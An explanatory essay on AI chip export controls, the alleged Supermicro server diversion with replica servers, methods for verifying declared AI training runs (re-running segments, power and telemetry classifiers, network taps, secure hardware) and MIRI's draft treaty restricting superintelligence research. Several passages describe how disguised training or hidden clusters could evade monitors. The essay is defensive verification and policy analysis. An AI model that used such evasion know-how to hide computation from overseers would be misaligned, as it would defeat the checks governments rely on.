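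Exporting advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China requires a licence. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the US Commerce Department added licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil only in November 2026. Before then, naming an end user in one of those countries could mean that the government did not review the sale in advance.

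The seller's compliance staff usually make the first check. They read the customer's documents and can hold a shipment or audit the customer. The government can check later, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that it suspected of diverting chips. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked the chipmaker Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. A month later, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

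Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce did not add the company to its Entity List of restricted foreign firms until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. The government had announced no charges against Megaspeed when it published the timeline that month.

### The allegations

The main public account of the Supermicro case is a Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the indictment. The department cautions readers to treat every fact in it as an allegation.

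Prosecutors charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of a US server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer in their press release, but Supermicro confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that all three were associated with the company. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

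Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as though for the firm's own use. The defendants and those executives allegedly prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user. Company-1 then allegedly had the servers repackaged and sent on to China without a licence.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. The press release does not give a total for the servers that reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

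Company-1 accounted for one dollar in 20 of Supermicro's earnings from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Supermicro's compliance team held shipments and began audits as the orders grew. If so, the team's screening flagged the right customer, and the failure came in the follow-up. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for the servers it was buying.

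The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones, including at a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025. They allegedly used some of the same replicas again that December for a Commerce Department inspection. The Department of Justice calls this an "attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say whether the inspector was deceived.

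### The case in December 2026

Liaw pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena, and his lawyer argued that the company's response could help the defence. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

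Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but changed his plea in October. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) says he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea makes it much more likely that some kind of scheme existed, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or that Liaw or Chang is guilty.

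Investigators are still collecting evidence. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that US prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about the alleged diversion of Supermicro's products, but regard it as a witness. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which says it has been responsive.

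### Why the checks may have failed

If the allegations are true, the end-user documents were inaccurate, and the leases that seemed to support them were false. Asking Company-1 for more documents would have added little, because the same people would have supplied them. The landlords named in the leases could have given better evidence.

A review of documents can also miss a problem by looking at too few of them. In 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, a board member led an internal investigation that examined 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone had diverted products or tried to evade export controls. Gerut notes that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. The 11 transactions may not have included a sale to Company-1. A second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, covered the transactions in the indictment and some sales to other customers.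 It found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme.

Visiting a warehouse is a better test than reading a lease, but only if the inspector checks more than the number and appearance of the objects inside. Thousands of what look like servers could equally be real ones held by an honest buyer whose data centre isn't ready, or replicas.

A stronger inspection would have to confirm that each machine is the one the manufacturer sold, and that it works and contains the chips it should. Replicas would fail both checks. But a genuine, working server can be moved the day after the inspection, so someone also has to confirm its location afterwards.

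Inspectors don't need to switch on every machine. If a share *f* of the machines in a large warehouse are replicas and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one replica = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the servers on display are replicas, testing five will find at least one replica 97% of the time. If only 5% are replicas, testing five will find one just 23% of the time, and the inspector needs 59 tests for a 95% chance. These percentages apply only if the inspector chooses the machines and the tests are sound. In the alleged scheme, the real servers had already gone to China, so almost any machine on display would have failed. Testing can also be awkward, since a large AI server needs far more power than an ordinary socket supplies.

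The Department of Justice cites other kinds of evidence. It says surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and it describes encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme. It does not say what first led investigators to the defendants.

A scheme of this size would involve many people who could report it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward those who do. An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval after the Senate vote.

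The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* calls the export controls an honour system that relies almost entirely on the buyer's declared end use and on every intermediary's compliance. This is slightly overstated, since compliance staff held shipments, auditors visited and the government sent an inspector. But according to the indictment, the people under suspicion were involved in nearly everything the company's auditors saw.

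### Proposals to verify where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to show that advanced chips have not been diverted. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, to the extent practicable. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee vote was 42–0 and that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

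Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the verification mechanism could be a facility inspection, a company attestation or a location signal from the chip. These differ greatly in strength. An attestation is another declaration, so a regulator who accepted it alone would be using one statement to check another.

A location signal can provide independent evidence. One method is to send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds and light covers *c* kilometres a second:

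greatest possible distance to the chip = c × t / 2

Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km, which rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because networks often cause delays. No reply at all could mean that the chip is in China, or that it is broken or still in its box. The method also needs a secure way to confirm that the reply comes from the right chip.

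The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

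Nvidia's later actions support Foster. At the end of November 2026 the company said it would require customers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI computing to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. So the technology exists in some form, although it may fail if an owner tries to fake a processor's location.

Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that industry leaders doubt tracking would fully curb the illicit trade. They are probably right, but tracking can be worthwhile even if some determined smugglers evade it. Security is a more serious worry. Intruders could attack any software that reports on a customer's machines from inside them, so regulators would need outside experts to test it before making it compulsory.

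Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. It lists "periodic" audits as one option, and these need not be random or at short notice. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors use surprise for good reason. Surprise matters in the Supermicro case because the replicas were allegedly in place before the government's inspection. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait for the requirement to take effect.

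The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the Act's text has changed little and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the final package.

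### What a true statement leaves out

An end-user statement can be true without showing which AI model someone trains on the chips. A data centre company in Malaysia may honestly declare that it will run the servers itself, keep them at the stated location and pass every inspection, then rent them over the internet to a developer in another country. In a letter that MeriTalk describes, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

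Commerce's November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. Its licensing requirements depend partly on what suppliers know about whom a data centre will serve. Suppliers will therefore have to ask, and the answers will again be declarations. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also aims to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely.

A complete and accurate list of a data centre's customers would still not show what each customer trains. A customer could use the same servers to train a weather model one month and a model that finds software flaws the next, without moving any chips. An inspector would need evidence of what the chips compute to tell the two apart.

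## Checking declared uses of large AI computing clusters

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes how an outsider could check what a data centre's chips compute. A developer would confidentially declare what its AI chips did, and a verifier, such as a government or an international agency, would check that the declaration was accurate and complete.

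The scheme covers only computing jobs that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Developers would declare the chips they own and, for each such job, the code, the data, some intermediate results and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves). A government could then enforce rules about any of these, for example that a developer must run certain safety tests before it releases a model widely.

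### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues split the task into two goals, each with two parts. To confirm that declared uses follow the rules, the verifier must establish that:

- the developer really did the declared work, and the work produced the declared results
- the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities

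To confirm that there are no large undeclared uses, it must establish that:

- the chips in known clusters did no other large job
- nobody has a hidden cluster, either inside a known data centre or somewhere else

The scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer with something to hide will choose the method of evasion that the verifier is least likely to detect. If the verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, its chance of catching such a developer is about 20%.

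### The six layers

The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence, which it calls layers. Each could in principle cover all four parts, so a verifier that uses several has a backup if one fails.

| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they used | Versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
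| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs development, and the most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | Meters record power use and other signals, and the verifier repeats samples of the declared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | Could start soon |
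| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are simpler, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Intelligence work doesn't need the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

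### Re-running part of a training run

The obvious way to check a declared training run is to repeat it and compare the two models. That would cost as much as the original run, and it would not work anyway. As Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *SciCheck*, two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights because they start from different random numbers. But a short stretch of training is repeatable if the verifier begins with the same weights and uses the same data in the same order. Their system works roughly like this:

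1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the weights at the start and the end, the order of the data and the other settings needed to resume training.
2. It publishes a hash of these records, a short code calculated from them that would no longer match if anyone altered them. This commits the developer to the records without revealing them.
3. The verifier picks segments using a random number that did not exist when the developer made the commitment.
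4. The developer hands over those segments, and the verifier checks them against the hash.
5. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the declared weights at the end. Chips introduce tiny differences in arithmetic, so the verifier allows a small tolerance.

The formula for finding replica servers in a warehouse applies here too. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then:

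chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of segments that are false | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The length of the run hardly affects the chance of finding a problem, provided the run is much longer than the sample. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the computation but have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the segments. If only ten segments were false, the checks would miss all of them about 97% of the time. The method therefore suits rules about the bulk of a training run better than rules that a developer could break with one small batch of data.

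The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the verifier will pick or change the records afterwards, and that a false segment always fails when the verifier repeats it. If a false segment failed only half the time, the chance of detection in the 1% case would drop from 95% to 78%. The verifier also needs trusted computers that behave enough like the developer's.

The verifier also has to assume that nobody could have produced the records without doing the training. This is harder to justify, because a match shows only that the declared steps lead to the declared weights. Baker and colleagues suggest additional tests, such as checking whether the starting weights and the order of the data were random, and whether each saved model has memorized its most recent training data. They say it is unclear which tests would be enough.

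Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 runs with three kinds of small neural network. Its F1 score for catching falsified runs was between 0.91 and 0.98, it rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs, and the results for fully fabricated segments roughly matched the formula. But the networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, while leading language models have many billions. The sampled checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network, mostly because the verifier trained its own reference model. That would be impractical for the largest models, so a workable scheme would have to rely on the sampled checks.

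*Training Witnesses* (2026) proves a limit of the same form for a related check, in which the verifier samples individual values from a saved model to confirm that the model is the one the developer committed to.

Checking declared segments cannot reveal undeclared chips. Suppose a company truthfully declares the work of 10,000 chips and runs another 10,000 in a building it never mentions. All the declared segments are genuine, so *f* is 0 and the chance of finding a false one is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0, however many the verifier checks. To find the other building, the verifier would have to trace chips from the factory onwards or learn of it from staff or intelligence agencies.

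### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer might also use its declared chips for a job it leaves out of its records. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier measures how long the chips were active and works out how much of that time the declared jobs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. If meters show that 10,000 chips were active for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, the declared run leaves about 3.1 million unexplained.

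The developer may have hidden a second job, or its software may simply be inefficient. At 28% utilisation, the same run would account for nearly all of the 10 million chip-hours. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. The paper proposes estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest developers reach it. They might pay for this help, since greater efficiency would lower their power bills.

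Power readings alone are not enough to confirm a cluster's declared use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work such readings could rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy a chip uses per operation varies so much that the same reading fits very different amounts of computing. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in the declared number format, and chips run faster in some other formats. A schedule designed to test the method hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

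With the tightest restrictions considered, which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is still the capacity of 590 chips. Power meters are therefore much more useful alongside re-running than on their own.

### Telling training from other work

A verifier could make a simpler check of whether a chip is training a model at all. The main alternative is inference, which means running a finished model. Four experiments tested this check with different signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including temperature, power and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around a chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying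 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but compared the current only with recordings of the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
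| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 chip, tested on models the classifier had not seen | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip running a small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained prohibited training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings, five minutes at a time | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a 1% false-alarm rate |

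Large training runs can be detected from outside because their chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the data centre detector.

Training is harder to detect when someone tries to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised work. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the chips' readings, and ensuring this would require special hardware. In the data centre simulation, the most effective disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

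Kimpson's method needs no examples of prohibited work, so the verifier does not have to guess what a violator might try. It does need complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. That mistake is easy to notice, but other faults in the recordings caused the system to miss training without warning.

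A real cluster would also produce more false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips that seem to be training at once.

Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification as a supplement to the six layers because it is too coarse to complete any of the four parts. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip is training something, without identifying the model or the data.

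### Network taps and trustworthy hardware

A verifier can learn more by checking a cluster's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a cluster. The developer would store the data. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and a secure facility would check whether the corresponding data matched the declared work. By the same formula as for re-running, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who had misreported 0.1% of the records.

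The design lets the developer see everything the device sends to the verifier and confirm that it sends only hashes. The device is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of hidden work out through the monitored cables unnoticed, but it would not prevent the work itself inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues had not built one, though they expected a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

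Taps between the chips would reveal more of the work, but Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to process data immediately or keep only a random sample.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting network traffic instead of recording it. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry text, so the group could answer users' questions. It would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

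The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job's code, data and results. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets a verifier run an agreed test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology, and engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a chip after manufacture.

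An alternative is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists signs of frontier-scale training that this hardware could check for, including the number of chips used, steady use near peak speed and the pattern of communication between chips.

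### From verified computing to capability and purpose

If all these checks work, the verifier can learn exactly how much computing went into a model. Lawmakers have often used that total as a rough measure of capability. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computing a given capability needs. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a capability that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at first would take 10²⁶ two years later. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more of the models it was meant to catch, even if every developer reports honestly.

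The old US reporting rule would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports his statement that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

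Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base shared limits on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
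|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different capabilities. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining loss.

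A count of all the computing would include that later stage but still miss gains in efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Speaking personally, the employee preferred Pachocki's measure to computing totals because much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing more efficiently.

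Verified computing is still useful for assessing capability, because it can establish which model a training run produced, so the verifier knows it is testing the right one. Kaplan also favours testing models after training, along with other evidence such as how much AI is speeding up research. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so a verifier could have the right model and still fail to measure the capabilities that matter.

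Purpose is harder to verify. The hypothetical team whose program attacks chatbots could declare its training run truthfully, and every repeated segment would match whether the team meant to report the faults it found or sell them. A verifier who found a large collection of virus genomes in the training data could tell what the model was about, and a rule could ban such data, but the verifier could not tell from the genomes whether the developer wanted to design vaccines or weapons.

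Baker and colleagues accept that a fixed limit on computing or capability probably cannot hold indefinitely. They think verification should concentrate on the most advanced models, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become cheap. Governments that needed more time could also restrict AI chip manufacturing, which the paper describes as costly.

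### Cost, secrecy and readiness

Cost is an obvious objection, because precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip. The paper cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Replacing chips that have faulty security features would cost far more, about $120 billion for 4 million chips at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues reply that verifiers could add simple sensors to existing equipment, and could use one per rack of servers if they accepted a larger margin of error. Re-running needs only small samples, so a few small clusters might be enough for the analysis.

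Developers will also worry about secrecy, since their declarations would contain their most valuable code and model weights. The paper's solution is a trusted cluster, where the verifier would supply and operate the computers and the developer would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". This is plausible in principle, but both sides would have to trust a facility that nobody has yet built for this purpose. The location of chips is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

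The objection about readiness is the strongest, and the paper largely concedes it. In early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems it lists. The 2026 experiments are real progress, but none used a working cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, and the other classification studies used one chip or a simulation.

Both proposals would start with methods that need less technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for missing tools, because inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues would rely at first on staff and intelligence while engineers run pilot projects and security experts try to break the new devices. This approach may become less effective over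 time, because as AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will know enough about a project to report it.

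## A proposed treaty ban on some AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that would restrict some research as well as large training runs. The treaty covers research because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, so a limit on computing alone would eventually miss dangerous models trained on too few chips for inspectors to find. The text appeared in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

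No government backs the draft. Its drafters say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of an agreement that countries might reach in stages. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its introduction, the drafters acknowledge that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

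The proposed treaty is meant to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the checks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

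### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would eventually take less than 10²², and nobody would need approval to train it:

years until no approval is needed = log(10²⁴ / 10²²) / log(3) ≈ 4.2

Sixteen H100s can do 10²² operations in about a week. The real rate of progress may be much higher. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that "catch-up" progress, which reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, the same fall would take less than 14 months.

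Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computing than current methods. The 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that, in the long run, better algorithms will let developers build ASI on widely accessible hardware.

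### What Article VIII covers

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to spread training across sites outside monitored facilities, or to get round the FLOP limits
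- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The article exempts and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Like the US definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, this condition depends on the research's effects. Applicants therefore cannot avoid the ban by rewording their proposals, but someone has to predict the effects.

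The Technical Body's Research Controls division, to which every member country would send a representative, would class restricted research as either "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. The division could change the definitions as the field developed, although the United States and China could each veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the definitions immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

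Critics can object that the boundary is vague, since the draft puts no numbers on "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically". Scher and colleagues defend their FLOP limits partly by arguing that numbers prevent disputes over qualitative language. For research, they rely on the division to make everyday rulings, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets. This would probably work for routine questions, but less well when the United States and China disagreed about a valuable project, because either could block a change to the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's lead author, examines how to check compliance but leaves open which research to ban.

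### Three invented proposals

Suppose three teams submit these proposals to the division:

| Proposal | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We will develop a method that trains general-purpose language models with a tenth of the computing." | Restricted, because a tenfold cut is surely dramatic | Whether the method works |
| "We will train an existing type of image classifier to find eye disease in 50,000 retinal photographs." | Exempt, because the method is old and the use is medical | Whether the team does only this |
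| "We will write a compiler that makes scientific software run 30% faster on existing machines." | Very little | Whether it also makes AI training cheaper, and by how much |

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. The third proposal doesn't mention AI, but training a large model, like running many scientific simulations, consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. A compiler that speeds up those simulations may well speed up training too.

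The November draft would probably allow the compiler project, since a general compiler is hardly a method for training AI and a 30% gain is not dramatic. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is stricter. Its Article VIII covers any improvement, however small, to the methods used to create frontier models if it makes AI development, deployment or use more efficient. Its Article II counts ways of dividing work among chips as one of those methods, so a compiler that did this automatically could be restricted.

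The compiler would not reduce the number of operations in a training run, so the FLOP limits would apply as before. It would mainly help someone with few chips. Sixteen H100s performing 10²² operations a week would need 100 weeks to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, or about 77 weeks if the compiler made their software run 30% faster.

Reviewers would need the code to judge the project, because it would show whether the compiler is designed for AI chips or can split a job between distant sites. They could also train a small model with and without the compiler and compare the training times. That test could mislead them, because some of the most important improvements in AI have had different benefits at small and large scales, as Scher points out. The staff could explain who asked for the compiler and who will receive it.

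The first team could also make its proposal look more like the second team's. The team might truthfully promise "a way to learn from fewer medical images" and leave out that the method works just as well on text. Only someone who examined the method would find out.

The compiler also illustrates the objection that a ban would harm ordinary science. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to do negligible damage outside AI, even if the rules have to be fairly broad within it. The November wording on training methods is consistent with that hope, but the website's wording is not. The chip restrictions are harder to keep narrow in either version, because advances in manufacturing AI chips can also improve chips for phones and scientific computers.

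### What earlier restrictions achieved

The United States has restricted research before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out, a doctrine known as "born secret". The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Secrecy may have slowed other countries, but they also needed scarce materials and easily noticed plants to process them, so how much the restrictions on information contributed is unclear.

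Cryptography is a closer comparison, since an encryption method, like a training algorithm, is information that anyone with a suitable computer can use. The US government classed encryption as a munition and controlled its export. Academics still published the central ideas of modern encryption in the 1970s, and a programmer later released a free encryption program on the internet. American companies, however, had to sell weaker encryption abroad while the controls lasted. The government relaxed them in 1996 and dropped most of the rest in 2000. The controls seem to have held back products more than ideas. An AI treaty might do better, because it would bind the leading countries and also control the chips.

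The law is also unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to the encryption controls, an appeals court treated computer code as protected speech but later withdrew its decision. Scher (2025) notes that neither case is binding in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier draft. He uses such precedents to argue that a research ban is possible, but he doesn't claim it would be easy.

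### Interviews, employment records and auditors

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that explains the rules to researchers, punishes violations and takes reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China would not trust each other's agencies to report a secret government project, so the article also suggests international checks.

One outside check is to interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring areas. Scher gives the example of someone who has left an AI company and says their start-up makes a permitted product. In the compiler case, interviewers could ask each engineer separately which programs the team uses for testing and why it hired a specialist in language models. A false story is harder to keep consistent across several interviews than in one written proposal.

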